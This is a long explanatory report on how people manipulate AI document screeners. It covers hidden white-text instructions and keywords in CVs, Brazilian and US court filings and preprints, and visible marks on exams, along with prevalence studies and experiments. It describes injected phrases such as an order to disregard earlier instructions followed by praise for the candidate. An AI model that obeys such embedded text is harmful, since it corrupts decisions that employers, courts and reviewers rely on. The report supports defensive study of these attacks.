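# Low-skill manipulation of AI document screeners by the people being screened

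## What an AI document screener reads and how the person screened can mark it

An AI document screener reads a submitted document and scores, ranks, summarises or sorts it for use in a decision. Employers run screeners on CVs, and schools, insurers, research funders and courts have started to run them on exam papers, claims, proposals and petitions. Screeners are most widely used in hiring. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, cites a World Economic Forum figure that roughly 90% of employers use AI to filter or rank CVs.

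Some people screened by these systems add marks to their documents for the AI to read, such as a line of white text, a yellow highlight, a row of ticks or a stamp reading "approved". Adding one takes a minute and no technical training. Whether it can have any effect depends on what the screener takes in and what happens to that input afterwards, which is easiest to see by following one CV.

### From upload to decision

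Suppose a woman applies for an IT support job. She writes her CV in a word processor, saves it as a PDF and uploads it to the employer's site.

A PDF stores text as characters, each with a font, size, colour and position. Software can extract these characters, called the text layer, without drawing the page. It can also draw the page and save it as a picture, called the page image, which shows the page as a person would see it. In an honest CV, the text layer and the page image nearly match. If the applicant sets a line in the same colour as the page background, the characters stay in the text layer but a reader sees blank space. A scan or phone photo of a paper document starts out with no text layer.

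Screeners differ in whether they pass the model a document's text, images of its pages, or both. The software consultancy 8th Light tells applicants that its matching tool analyses the text of the résumé. For models that accept images but not PDFs, *llm-pdf-to-images* (Willison, 2025) is a small tool that turns each page into a JPEG. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, Claude models receive every page as an image along with the extracted text. An employer who doesn't know which of these its product uses can't tell which marks reach the model.

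Many hiring systems then break the CV into fields. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of nearly 200,000 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ, describes a typical system as one that sorts the text into skills, experience and education, and often applies keyword rules before any more elaborate analysis. This step may drop a stray sentence that fits no field, but a list of skills fits even if a human can't see it on the page.

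The fields, or the whole text, then go into a prompt. UNU's *Research Project* describes a prototype that the United Nations University built for experiments, not as its official hiring system. Its prompt contains instructions, which the recruiter can edit, followed by the data and then the required output format. The applicant wrote much of the data, and she may have put a hidden instruction in it. This is text that a human is unlikely to notice and that tells the model how to judge the document. If she has, the model receives it in the same prompt as the recruiter's instructions.

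Then comes the score. At its most detailed setting the UNU prototype computes

final score = 0.20 × education and experience + 0.40 × required skills + 0.35 × match with the job's responsibilities + 0.05 × cultural fit.

The required-skills part is an average over categories of skill, four of them in UNU's worked example. Each category's score starts as the share of the required skills that the candidate has. If a category needs three skills and the applicant has one, she scores 0.33. If she adds the other two as hidden keywords (unseen skills, qualifications or job-advert text meant for the software to count as content) and the model treats them as recent, the category score rises to 1.00, the average over four categories rises by 0.17 and the final score rises by about 0.07. That could lift her over a cut-off she had narrowly missed, but it would do little for someone far below it.

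The prototype has a partial check on this. It can compare the CV with written answers to screening questions, and an outright contradiction multiplies the category score by 0.4. The applicant's 1.00 becomes 0.40, which removes nearly all of the gain. Ordinary code recounts the skills and does the arithmetic, so the model can't change the calculation. But the model produces the list of skills from the documents, so a mark that affects the list can still change the score.

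Other screeners give different outputs. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, has employers choose and weight their criteria, then sorts applicants into categories such as strong, good, partial and limited. Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review* describes a verdict of met, not met or undecided on each criterion. Screeners can also rank applicants. For its experiments, *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) gave a model one job description and ten résumés and asked for a strict order from best to worst, in which one applicant can move up only if another moves down.

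The cut-off may be a pass mark, a category, or the number of people the employer has time to interview. A human may then review the applicants. Greenhouse states that its matching tool doesn't advance or reject anybody and that recruiters make every such decision, but those recruiters see a pool that the software has already sorted, and they can use its categories to set their priorities. Other arrangements leave people out of the first step. In an integration that Huminology announced with Ashby, software scores the CV, and applicants who meet the criteria can get an automatic invitation to a first interview conducted by an AI.

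Exam grading works in much the same way. Perš, Muhovič and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models*, scanned students' handwritten answers and gave the scans to a multimodal model, one that takes images as well as text. A first stage checks which questions have an answer. Three separate model calls then grade each task, and a supervising model merges the three drafts into one grade. Disagreements can trigger a manual review, which they estimate would happen in about 17% of cases. In the rest, the lecturer might never look at what else the student drew on the page.

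### Why a model can take content for a command

Hidden instructions are a form of prompt injection, a term from 2022. David C explains the problem with a CV screener in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The developer writes an instruction to score the CV, attaches the CV as data, and treats the model's reply as though the model kept the two firmly separate. It doesn't, so it may carry out a command in the CV. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the person who wrote the command never had access to the AI system and only supplied a document it later processed.

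The post's title refers to an older weakness in websites, where a visitor could type a database command into a form and the database would run it. Programmers fixed that with parameterised queries, which define the command in advance so that the database cannot run anything the visitor types. Language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and the recruiter's sentence and the applicant's sentence are both simply part of that text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for databases.

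Models follow the right instructions most of the time, but the way they learn to do so also makes them vulnerable. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes instruction training as working implicitly, through position, formatting conventions and statistical patterns. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the speaker more by how a text sounds than by its label. Developers can wrap the CV in tags or warn the model that what follows is untrusted. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such measures useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

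A document can mislead an AI screener without anyone intending an attack. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) treats harmless text that happens to look like an instruction, such as to-do notes and formatting hints, as a frequent cause of real failures. A CV template with a forgotten "replace this paragraph" in it contains this kind of text.

Hidden keywords work even if the model never confuses content with commands. The model, or a plain keyword filter, counts "Python" as a skill because it is designed to count skills. Zhang and colleagues classify both hidden commands and hidden keywords as prompt injection, calling the first instruction injection and the second data injection, and other writers have followed them. For anyone defending a screener, the difference matters more than the shared label, because a model that had learned to ignore every command in a CV would still count the hidden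 keywords.

### What the page image adds

Text extraction discards most of a page's appearance. If the applicant highlights her last job title in yellow, the extracted text includes the title but not the highlighting. A tick she draws with a pen or a stamp she pastes in as a picture produces no characters, but a tick she types as a symbol does, as does the typed word "approved". A screener that works from text alone therefore misses many visible marks, meaning highlights, ticks, stamps, colours and labels that a human reader can also see.

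A multimodal model receives the pen marks and stamps on a page as well as the words. Stream, a software company, explains in *Visual Intelligence in Claude* that Claude's image input consists of patches of 28 by 28 pixels, each counting as one token. At the largest image size the newer models accept, one patch covers a square three to four millimetres wide on an A4 sheet. A pen tick fills several patches and a stamp fills dozens. These patches enter the same sequence of tokens as the words, and nothing in the format distinguishes patches that show the applicant's achievements from patches that show her decoration.

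A scan may not show who made a mark. A tick on a graded paper usually comes from the teacher, and a stamp on an office form usually comes from the office. A person who takes a fresh exam script from the pile knows that no teacher has marked it yet, but in a scan the student's own tick looks like a teacher's. This is a reason to expect that visible marks could sway a model, though how much they do has to be measured.

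White text is invisible in a page image but remains in the text layer. A screener that reads both the image and the text layer can be manipulated through either, but comparing the two can reveal hidden text.

### Four kinds of manipulation

The table gives an example of each of the four kinds in each of four settings. The hiring examples of a hidden instruction and hidden keywords match files that recruiters and researchers have found. The other examples are illustrations.

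| Kind | Hiring | Insurance | Grants | Grading | Could it also mislead a human? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | White text in a CV that tells the model to rate the applicant highly | Minute print on a repair invoice that tells the model to accept the claim | A line in the page colour that asks for a favourable summary | An unseen line in a typed essay that asks for full marks | Not directly: a reader is unlikely to notice it |
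| Hidden keywords | Skills from the job advert in white text | Unseen names of causes of damage that the policy covers | The funder's priority themes, repeated out of sight | Unseen technical terms that a good answer would contain | Not directly, for the same reason |
| Visible marks | Yellow highlighting on a job title | Green ticks beside each item on a damage list | A coloured "priority" label on the cover page | A tick that the student pens beside the student's own answer | Possibly, though a reader may see who made the mark and discount it |
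| Forged evidence | A false degree certificate | An altered photo of a damaged car | An invented letter of support | A false teacher's signature confirming a practical test | Yes |

A recruiter who never sees the hidden white text still sees the score it helped produce, and perhaps a summary that repeats the made-up skills as fact. The law firm Mintz notes in *AI Prompt Injections* that some applicant-tracking systems strip out formatting, which can accidentally reveal the hidden text to the reviewer.

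Forged evidence is a false document, photo or approval offered as proof of a fact. Unlike the other methods, it is much older than AI and could also fool a human clerk. In the CV example, it enters before the upload and can survive every later step because the text layer and the page image match. Whether a visible mark counts as forged evidence depends on what it asserts. A highlight asserts nothing that anybody could check, but a stamp in the name of an admissions office that never saw the form is a forgery, regardless of how its colour affects a model. The word "approved" with no name attached is a borderline case.

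Most people who make visible marks on a document are doing nothing wrong. Applicants have long put things in bold, and a student may tick off the parts of a question to keep track of them. A mark looks the same whatever the motive, so a highlight alone is poor evidence of an attempt to cheat.

### What counts as low-skill

Low-skill manipulation is what a person can do with a word processor, a pen or a phone, without programming or access to the model. Zhang and colleagues assume a similar attacker, an applicant who can edit a PDF freely and knows that employers often screen by software, but who cannot see the system's prompts or parsing rules or test a CV on it beforehand. Manipulation with a chatbot's help is still low-skill. One graduate in the New York Times article asked ChatGPT to write the hidden line for her, which takes even less skill than writing it herself.

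Optimised attacks fall outside the low-skill category. In these attacks, a program measures how far the model's output is from the one the attacker wants and repeatedly adjusts the inserted text to reduce the difference. The resulting text often looks like gibberish. Some versions need the model's internal weights, others need only the ability to send it queries, and a few need neither, but all need computation and the knowledge to set it up.

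Zhang and colleagues found no optimised attack among their résumés, which fits the idea that real applicants use simple methods. However, their main detector used a language model to judge whether each piece of hidden text was deliberate manipulation or an accident of file conversion, and it might have classified a string of gibberish as an accident. In one borderline case, the staffing firm ManpowerGroup found that a candidate had hidden more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot photo, which most people could not do with a word processor.

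### From white font to instructions

People hid keywords in résumés long before employers commonly screened with language models. Postgrad Australia, a careers site, quotes the Washington Post as saying that some people used white font "decades ago" to appear in recruiters' searches on job boards. The earliest hireEZ résumés, from 2019, also include hidden skills and job-related text.

The trick reached a wider public in the summer of 2023. In *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font*, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) relayed a Washington Post report that applicants were pasting keywords, or the whole job description, into their CVs in white text to target software that relied mainly on simple pattern matching. Schneier called the idea clever but doubted that it would get anyone a job, since a human would eventually notice the missing skills. In December 2024,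 Fortune (2024) described the trick as an old loophole that applicants had revived against AI screening.

Instructions to the model quickly became more common in 2025, according to recruiters, companies and candidates the New York Times interviewed, and spread through TikTok videos and Reddit forums. Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, found one addressed to ChatGPT at the bottom of an engineering CV only because he had turned all the text black for review. The 23-year-old applicant, who had picked up the idea on TikTok that July, did not get the job.

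In the hireEZ data, more than nine in ten of the manipulated résumés still used the older method, hidden keywords, and contained no command. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a command may disappear when the software sorts a CV into fields, while a false qualification goes straight into the field that the screener scores. They had no record of who was hired or rejected, so this remains a hypothesis about what works. Alternatively, most applicants may still be using a trick they learned for the old software.

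## Where manipulation has been found and how common it is

Confirmed cases come from job applications, court filings and scientific manuscripts, but only hiring has a measured rate. In the largest study, about one CV in a hundred contained text that appeared to be deliberately hidden, and about one in 1,400 contained a hidden instruction to an AI. For courts and scientific publishing, there are only counts of cases people happened to find.

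### The hireEZ CVs

Zhang and colleagues looked for hidden text in two sets of CVs from hireEZ. The first has 83,277 CVs from a product that matches applicants to jobs, about 5,000 for each month from July 2024 to November 2025. The second has 113,405 CVs from several companies' applicant-tracking systems, dating from July 2019 to December 2025. Software searched each PDF for text that a reader couldn't see, and a language model judged whether somebody had hidden it deliberately. This process flagged 993 CVs in the first set (1.19%) and 1,037 in the second (0.91%).

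The researchers checked samples by hand and estimated that about 86% of the flagged CVs contained real manipulation. The rest were false alarms, mostly caused by design elements, such as decorative text in the background colour, or by watermark fragments left by file converters. The software also missed some cases that a second detector caught. Correcting for both errors in the 62,029 CVs that went through both detectors gives a rate of about 1.2%, close to the rough figure of 1%.

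The 1% figure is a good estimate of how many CVs contain manipulation that these detectors can find, but the true rate may still be higher. Zhang and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. They read 100 of the CVs that both detectors had passed and found nothing hidden, but that result is statistically compatible with up to about 3% of passed CVs containing manipulation. At 3%, the detectors would have missed more manipulated CVs than they caught.

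The hidden text was purely professional content, with no instructions, in 90.5% of the flagged CVs in the first set and 95.7% in the second. Most often it was a list of skills. Other applicants copied in the requirements from the job advert, invented work history or achievements, or added a certificate. Roughly 140 of the nearly 200,000 CVs contained hidden instructions.

About 60% of those hidden instructions combined several techniques, typically an order to disregard earlier instructions followed by praise for the candidate. About 28% were simply requests to hire the candidate. A few imitated the result of a finished review that had approved the candidate for the next stage.

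The flagged CVs came from applicants of every kind. Engineering and IT had the most, mainly because so many of the applicants work in those fields. Rates were slightly higher for people with master's degrees than for those with bachelor's degrees (1.26% against 1.07% in the first set), and slightly higher for CVs from Asia and Europe than for those from North America. The rate for people with PhDs was about half the average, but that figure is based on 12 CVs across both sets. These differences are far too small to predict which applicants have hidden something, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using them that way.

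The rate may also include CVs from applicants who did not intend to cheat. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, said that some applicants may have used templates that already contained hidden text (Kingery 2026, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Duke University). The study did not measure whether anyone gained from the hidden text. The researchers had no record of hiring decisions, and they chose not to test manipulated CVs on live hiring systems because this could have harmed real applicants.

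### Whether it is increasing

The abstract of the hireEZ study describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, but the paper's results show a rise followed by a fall. In the set of CVs that covers the longer period, the flagged share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the other set, which starts in July 2024, the share fell from about 1.5% to about 1.0%.

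The estimated number of manipulated CVs still rose, because the number of CVs received grew faster than the flagged share fell. Zhang and colleagues estimated monthly totals for hireEZ's matching product by multiplying the two figures. Kingery's article reports a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025. If the share fell by a third over that period, a sevenfold rise requires about ten times as many CVs. The rise would then mostly reflect hireEZ's growth rather than a change in applicants' habits.

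The share peaked in 2024 and declined in 2025, while the workload of checking the files kept growing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection drove the increase and fear of being caught drove the decline, but they didn't test either explanation. Applicants could also have switched to methods the detector misses.

Recruiters told the New York Times that hidden instructions rose sharply in 2025, while the overall share of flagged CVs was falling. Both can be true, because the paper's trend figures combine instructions with hidden keywords, and instructions are a small enough part of the total that they could multiply without changing it much. Instructions made up 9.5% of flagged CVs in the more recent set and 4.3% in the longer one, which would fit with growth, although the two sets also come from different sources.

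### Why other figures run from 1% to 41%

Three other figures for hiring circulate widely. Two come from company statements in the New York Times article that The Star reprinted, and the third from a survey Greenhouse published in 2025.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | CVs with text that a detector judged to be deliberately hidden, 2019 to 2025 | about 1% |
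| Greenhouse, in The Star | CVs containing a "trick", first half of 2025 | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup, in The Star | CVs with hidden text, among those the firm scans with AI | about 10% |
| Greenhouse's survey | Job seekers who say they have used the trick | 41% |

Greenhouse's 1% figure agrees with the hireEZ result, but it is weaker support than it looks because it is the company's own estimate and the article doesn't say what counted as a trick or how Greenhouse searched for it. Greenhouse handles about 300 million applications a year, so 1% would be about three million.

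ManpowerGroup's figure of about 100,000 CVs a year covers all hidden text, much of which is accidental, so it should exceed a count of deliberate manipulation. In the hireEZ data, simple rules about size and colour flagged about 2% of CVs as possibly containing hidden text, and the language model classified roughly half of those as deliberate. The difference in definition could therefore account for a factor of two, but the gap is a factor of ten. ManpowerGroup may also search more of the file (it found code inside the data of a photo), set looser thresholds, or attract different applicants. Without a published method there is no way to tell, and its 10% shouldn't be read as the share of applicants who cheat.

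The survey counts people, while the other sources count documents. Someone who hid text in one CV and sent fifty ordinary ones is a "yes" in the survey but accounts for only one flagged CV in fifty-one. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If 41% of job seekers use hidden text but only 1% of CVs contain it, those users must include it in about one application in forty, assuming they apply for as many jobs as everyone else. People who believe a trick works are unlikely to use it so rarely. It is more likely that many respondents interpreted the question more broadly, for example to include copying the advert's keywords into the visible text, or that the people who answered differ from applicants in general. The document counts are the better guide to how many manipulated files to expect in an inbox.

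### What recruiters and applicants report

Recruiters in the New York Times article react differently to the hidden text they find. Natalie Park, who recruits for the e-commerce company Commercetools, finds it almost every week and rejects the candidate each time, because she wants people who present themselves honestly. Louis Taylor phoned the applicant whose hidden line he had found and described the call as partly an apology and partly a laugh. He said that some managers see a stroke of genius and others see deceit. ManpowerGroup acknowledged that some instructions get past its checks and are found only later, including one that told the model always to rank a particular candidate first.

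Some applicants are convinced that hidden text helped them. The graduate who asked ChatGPT to write her hidden line had applied for roughly 60 psychology jobs with her normal CV and got one interview. With the altered CV, she applied for about 30 and got six interviews, and one employer hired her. A technology consultant in London received five interview invitations within days of uploading a CV with hidden instructions, though at least one recruiter found the text and rejected him.

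The graduate's numbers differ between the two batches by more than chance would usually produce. But she sent the second batch later and to different employers, and nobody knows how many of those employers used an AI screener. Applicants also have less reason to tell a reporter about the trick if it didn't work.

### The Parauapebas case

Courts leave better records. A judge who finds hidden text has to describe it, hear the person responsible and give reasons for a sanction.

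The 3rd Labour Court of Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, issued Brazil's first published sanction on 12 May 2026. *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin's article for the Mato Grosso bar association, describes the judgment in detail. Two lawyers had filed an ordinary employment claim worth R$842,500, for recognition of an employment relationship, overtime, severance and hazard pay. The petition contained an instruction, in white text on the white page, for any AI to contest it only superficially and not challenge its documents, regardless of the AI's other instructions.

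In a Brazilian lawsuit the defendant contests the petition, so the wording points first to AI that the other side's lawyers might use. The court thought the lawyers were also targeting its own tools. According to the translation in Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, it found that they wanted to produce either a superficial response or a biased draft judgment. The defendant never responded to the claim, so the instruction had no response to weaken. The court decided the claim partly in the claimant's favour by default.

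The court fined the lawyers jointly 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250 or $16,000. The legal maximum was 20%. The court also reported them to the state bar and to the labour court's internal inspectors. Brazilian law normally leaves the punishment of lawyers to the bar, but the judge held that this protection covers legitimate advocacy, not sabotage of the judicial system. The court did not penalise the client, because drafting a petition is the lawyer's job. It also held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not an AI read it.

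The lawyers reject the fine and say they meant to protect their client from AI, according to Tavares (2026), in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*, a BBC News Brasil report.

Accounts differ on how the text was found. Sagin writes that the court noticed irregularities while examining the document and then changed the font colour. Zeller writes that Galileu, an AI tool used in Brazil's labour courts, identified the white text during the judge's review, and cites a report by the news site G1 that Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content. Tom's Hardware also credits the court's AI in its headline, *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. The accounts are compatible if the judge was reading the petition in Galileu when the alert appeared. The difference matters to anyone running a screener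 because G1 describes an automatic defence that worked, whereas Sagin says that Brazilian court systems in general have no such filter, judging by their public documentation, and depend mainly on human review.

### More cases in Brazil

Sagin predicted that Parauapebas would be the first of a series, and more cases followed within weeks. Tavares describes one in São Paulo that comes closest to an attack on a screener. A petition against a bank contained an invisible paragraph asking any AI agent to grant free legal aid and urgent relief and to summon the defendant. A court might let software sort or draft these routine early steps. The court says it found the paragraph through supervised use of its own AI tools. On 19 May the judge ordered the lawyer to explain, and his firm replied that many people work on its filings and that it was investigating where the text came from.

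In Ibirité, Minas Gerais, the law firm defending Banco BMG found an instruction on all 20 pages of an appeal, telling a chatbot to slant any summary towards the claimant. The judge fined the claimant's lawyer R$8,100. In June a judge in Sousa, Paraíba, fined another lawyer a total of R$32,800, as reported in PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). The bar in Rondônia provisionally suspended a lawyer who was still under investigation. It acted before the court's formal notice had arrived, according to Rondônia Dinâmica (2026).

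By September the practice had reached the Supreme Court. The court's IT department had built a tool to look for malicious interference, and it detected hidden text in a lawyer's filing, according to Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026). The lawyer represented a public servant who had lost her post in a dispute over the order of appointments. The same hidden passage appeared twice, with more than 400 words of argument for his side followed by the outcome he wanted. Macia's *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (2026) reports that when online voting opened on 25 September, two justices voted to fine him two minimum wages, or R$3,242. He had already admitted hiding the text. He said that his client knew nothing and that he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not examined his point. Justice Cristiano Zanin,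 whose office received the alert, said he doesn't use AI to analyse cases.

That filing falls between the two kinds of hidden text. Most of the passage was legal argument that the lawyer could have printed in black, so it resembles the hidden skills in a CV. Only the suggested outcome came close to an instruction.

In another Supreme Court case, related to the attacks of 8 January 2023, a lawyer was fined R$5,000 for an instruction in tiny letters at the top of a petition. He says he didn't know it was there and has appealed. RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) relays this from the television programme Fantástico, which on 1 November put the total at 83 cases across the state courts, the Superior Court of Justice and the Supreme Court. Ten days later the Superior Court of Justice, which had opened an internal investigation in May, was reporting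 hidden commands in at least 40 filings, according to Bonin's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (2026). The two totals may overlap.

Neither figure can be turned into a rate without knowing how many filings the courts searched. Brazil's national repository of court records held about 144 million cases by 2023, according to official figures that Sagin cites, so 83 could be nearly all of the manipulation or a tiny part of it. The dates also don't show when the practice began. The São Paulo petition dates from 2025 but came to light only in 2026, after courts had started looking.

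### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

In the Connecticut case, Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued a weight-loss surgery company, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. The court did not use an AI screener. On 24 July 2026, Elliott filed a motion for default, which asks a court to rule against a defendant for failing to respond in time. The court's chief clerk had already refused one such request.

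Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reproduces the findings in the decision. The plaintiff, Elliott, had put white text in tiny type under the motion's heading and again at the end, repeating it several times. The text instructed any AI model reading the motion to make its output agree with the filing and to work towards reversing the clerk's refusal. Part of the text also appeared in his next filing.

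Finding the hidden prompt injection did not require software. The two documents had more white space than Elliott's other filings, according to the court order quoted in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026). Judge Walter Spader Jr. noticed the gaps himself while reading on paper, according to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026).

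The judge ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him not to hide text. Elliott's next filing contained a hidden line of nonsense. On the morning of the hearing he filed two more documents, one with a hidden greeting and the other with a hidden link to a video.

At the hearing, Elliott said the first instruction was a citizen's audit of the court's AI systems. Some of his motions had come back with only the word "denied", and he wanted to know whether anybody was reading them. He said the later messages were a joke. The judge believed neither explanation, according to *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), which quotes the decision at length. Elliott could have raised the court's possible use of AI in visible text, and the judge treated the hiding as evidence of bad intent.

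Elliott defended the audit in an email to Koebler. He argued that nobody would discover the instruction if the court used no AI, and that if an AI found it, this would prove the court was using one, but he hadn't considered that a person might notice the gap on the page.

The decision of 6 August (docket number AAN-CV-25-6066141-S, according to the law firm Alston & Bird) revoked Elliott's permission to file electronically and required him to file on paper. Judge Spader called this the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct, and it left Elliott free to continue his lawsuit. Requiring paper is also an effective technical fix, because a printed document has no text layer and white ink doesn't show on white paper.

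The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text did not affect any ruling, but the judge punished the attempt, as in Parauapebas. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the decision-maker that the other side never sees. In support, he cited a Brazilian decision that he had read in a translation by Google's Gemini. Bush and Gray describe the ruling as apparently the first in the United States to sanction a prompt injection aimed at a court.

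### Hidden prompts in preprints

Scientists had done the same thing a year earlier. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden prompts in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before or during peer review. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and China, and most of the papers were in computer science. The prompts were instructions for AI reviewers to give a positive review or leave out any criticism. They were one to three sentences long, in white or very small type. The journal Nature then counted 18 such preprints in its own search. Zhang and colleagues cite the episode as one of the few real-world incidents on record before their study.

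One of the researchers, an associate professor at KAIST in South Korea, called the prompt inappropriate and said a paper would be withdrawn. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who hand their work to an AI when the conference forbids it.

That defence resembles Elliott's audit and is open to the same objection. A harmless instruction, such as a request to include an unusual word, would be enough for a trap or an audit, because it would reveal that an AI had written the response. An instruction to praise the paper or side with the plaintiff benefits its author if it works, but is no more useful to the reviewer or the court than a harmless one.

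Seventeen papers is very few for a server that receives more than 20,000 a month. However, the newspaper could search only public papers. The version that reviewers receive is usually confidential, and an author can add a hidden line to that version alone.

### Students, insurance claimants and grant applicants

None of the confirmed cases described so far involves a student's exam, an insurance claim or a grant application. In Kingery's article, Chen says the same thing could happen in places such as electronic exams and visa applications, but does not claim that anyone has recorded it there.

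The gap is weak evidence of how honest these groups are. The cases in hiring became known because a company opened its archive to researchers and recruiters talked to a newspaper. In court, an opponent has a strong reason to inspect the file. Schools, insurers and funders receive documents privately, often with no opposing party to check them, and have little to gain from publicising what they find. Until somebody searches a large set of essays, claims or proposals as Zhang and colleagues searched CVs, nobody can tell whether manipulation is rare in these areas or has gone undetected. Research grants deserve particular attention because applicants often also write papers for peer review.

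Insurance claimants send in edited photos of damage and altered invoices, and image-generating AI has made both easier to produce. This forged evidence contains nothing aimed at a model, so it is a different problem from manipulating a screener, though the two are easily confused. Figures for doctored claim photos therefore don't show how often claimants try to steer a screener. A widely copied figure of $180 million in insurance losses has no known primary source and should not be used as evidence.

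### Manipulation that these searches would miss

Visible marks are the largest omission. The hireEZ software searched only for text that a reader can't see, so the 1% doesn't include highlighted job titles, rows of green ticks or pasted stamps. The court cases have the same limit, because people spotted the manipulation in those filings through signs of hidden text, either odd gaps on the page or white letters that showed up when somebody changed the colour.

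These records also mostly leave out handwritten and scanned documents. A photographed page has no text layer to hide anything in, so a student trying to influence an AI grader on a handwritten exam would have to use marks the teacher could also see. Forged evidence also goes undetected, because its text layer matches its page image.

Hidden keywords may be going unnoticed in the courts. Every Brazilian and American filing described above contained something addressed to an AI or a conclusion for it to reach, which is obvious to anyone who sees it. A list of favourable precedents in white text would look like ordinary legal writing once extracted. In CVs, hidden keywords outnumber instructions by more than ten to one. Lawyers may have less use for them, because they can list as many precedents as they like in visible text, but a search for suspicious commands wouldn't reveal whether lawyers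 were hiding keywords.

Manipulation through visible marks would be harder to count than manipulation through hidden text, because most visible marks are innocent. A count of highlighted CVs would mainly measure people's formatting preferences.

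## How far highlights, ticks and stamps move a screener

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a tick, a written grade or an "approved" stamp changes an AI screener's verdict on a real CV, insurance claim or exam script. Researchers have tried similar marks on quiz questions, street photographs, AI-generated pictures and short texts. A mark changed most of a model's answers in some of these tests and almost none in others. These results are reason enough to test a screener, but they don't predict how it will respond.

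Such a test compares matched pairs, which are two versions of one document, with and without an added mark, scored by the same screener. The score shift is the average change in score across many pairs. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the decision changes, for instance from reject to pass. Most experiments on visible marks make this kind of comparison, but with material other than applications.

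### The closest tests to CVs, claims and exams

Studies of AI screening have varied many features of documents, but not marks such as highlights, ticks and stamps. *InsClaimBench* (2026) uses 3,780 car, property and health insurance cases built from real claim materials to test whether a model adjusts the payout when the facts of a claim change. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) changed the wording of CVs but kept the candidate's competence the same. Even the models that were best at identifying stronger candidates reversed a large fraction of their decisions when the wording changed.

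That result complicates any test of marks. If a screener reverses decisions when somebody rewords an achievement, some of the reversals that follow an added tick would have followed any small edit. The tick's effect is only the additional reversals it causes compared with a meaningless change.

*PopResume* (2026) comes closer to testing visual marks, because it gave models CVs as images and added synthetic profile photos to some of them. In 8 of 20 comparisons, the photo noticeably strengthened the direct effect of the applicant's demographic characteristics on the score. So a picture on a CV can affect the score when a model receives the page as an image. But unlike a green tick, a face carries information about the applicant's sex, age and ethnicity.

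The mock worksheets in *GradeTrap* (Dessai, 2026) are the nearest thing to a marked exam script. Dessai showed three models pictures of a worksheet with a question, a student's answer and a box containing a different answer, varying only the box's heading. The prompt told the models to solve the question independently and to ignore any student answer, highlight, grading mark or answer key in the image.

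Each of the 60 questions describes a practical trade-off with two defensible answers. Dessai first put every question to each model five times on a blank worksheet and kept those on which the model gave the same answer at least four times. On the test sheets, the student's answer matched the model's usual answer, and the box contradicted it. The table covers the 45 questions on which all three models were consistent, with 405 responses for each heading.

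| Heading above the contradicting answer | Responses that adopted it | Difference from the neutral heading, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative answer (neutral) | 5.4% | – |
| Peer review | 7.2% | +1.7 (−1.7 to +5.7) |
| Teacher review | 12.3% | +6.9 (+3.2 to +11.1) |
| Official answer key | 24.9% | +19.5 (+13.6 to +25.7) |

The same words in the same place were over four times as persuasive under the heading "official answer key" as under a neutral one, even though the models were told to ignore them. The official key added about 23 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 6 for GPT-5.6 Luna, measured on each model's own set of consistent questions.

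A cheating student would add a tick or a teacher's comment that agrees with the student's own answer, whereas the boxes in Dessai's experiment contradicted that answer. The boxes also supplied a complete rival answer, which gives a model much more to adopt than a bare tick does. Real exam questions also usually have a right answer. Dessai reports, without giving counts, a smaller trial with objective questions in which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes chose a wrong answer that carried a mark of authority. The effect therefore isn't confined to matters of opinion, but nobody knows how common it is on objective questions.

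### Marks that point to an answer

In *Beyond What They Say* (November 2026), Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues tested the effect of the mark alone. They showed models pictures of coloured shapes and asked, for example, what colour the eight-sided one was. They then asked again with a mark on the image that endorsed a wrong answer, keeping the question, the options and the shape's colour the same. The paper describes the marks only as visual endorsements and doesn't compare designs, so the results can't show whether a tick works better than a circle or an arrow.

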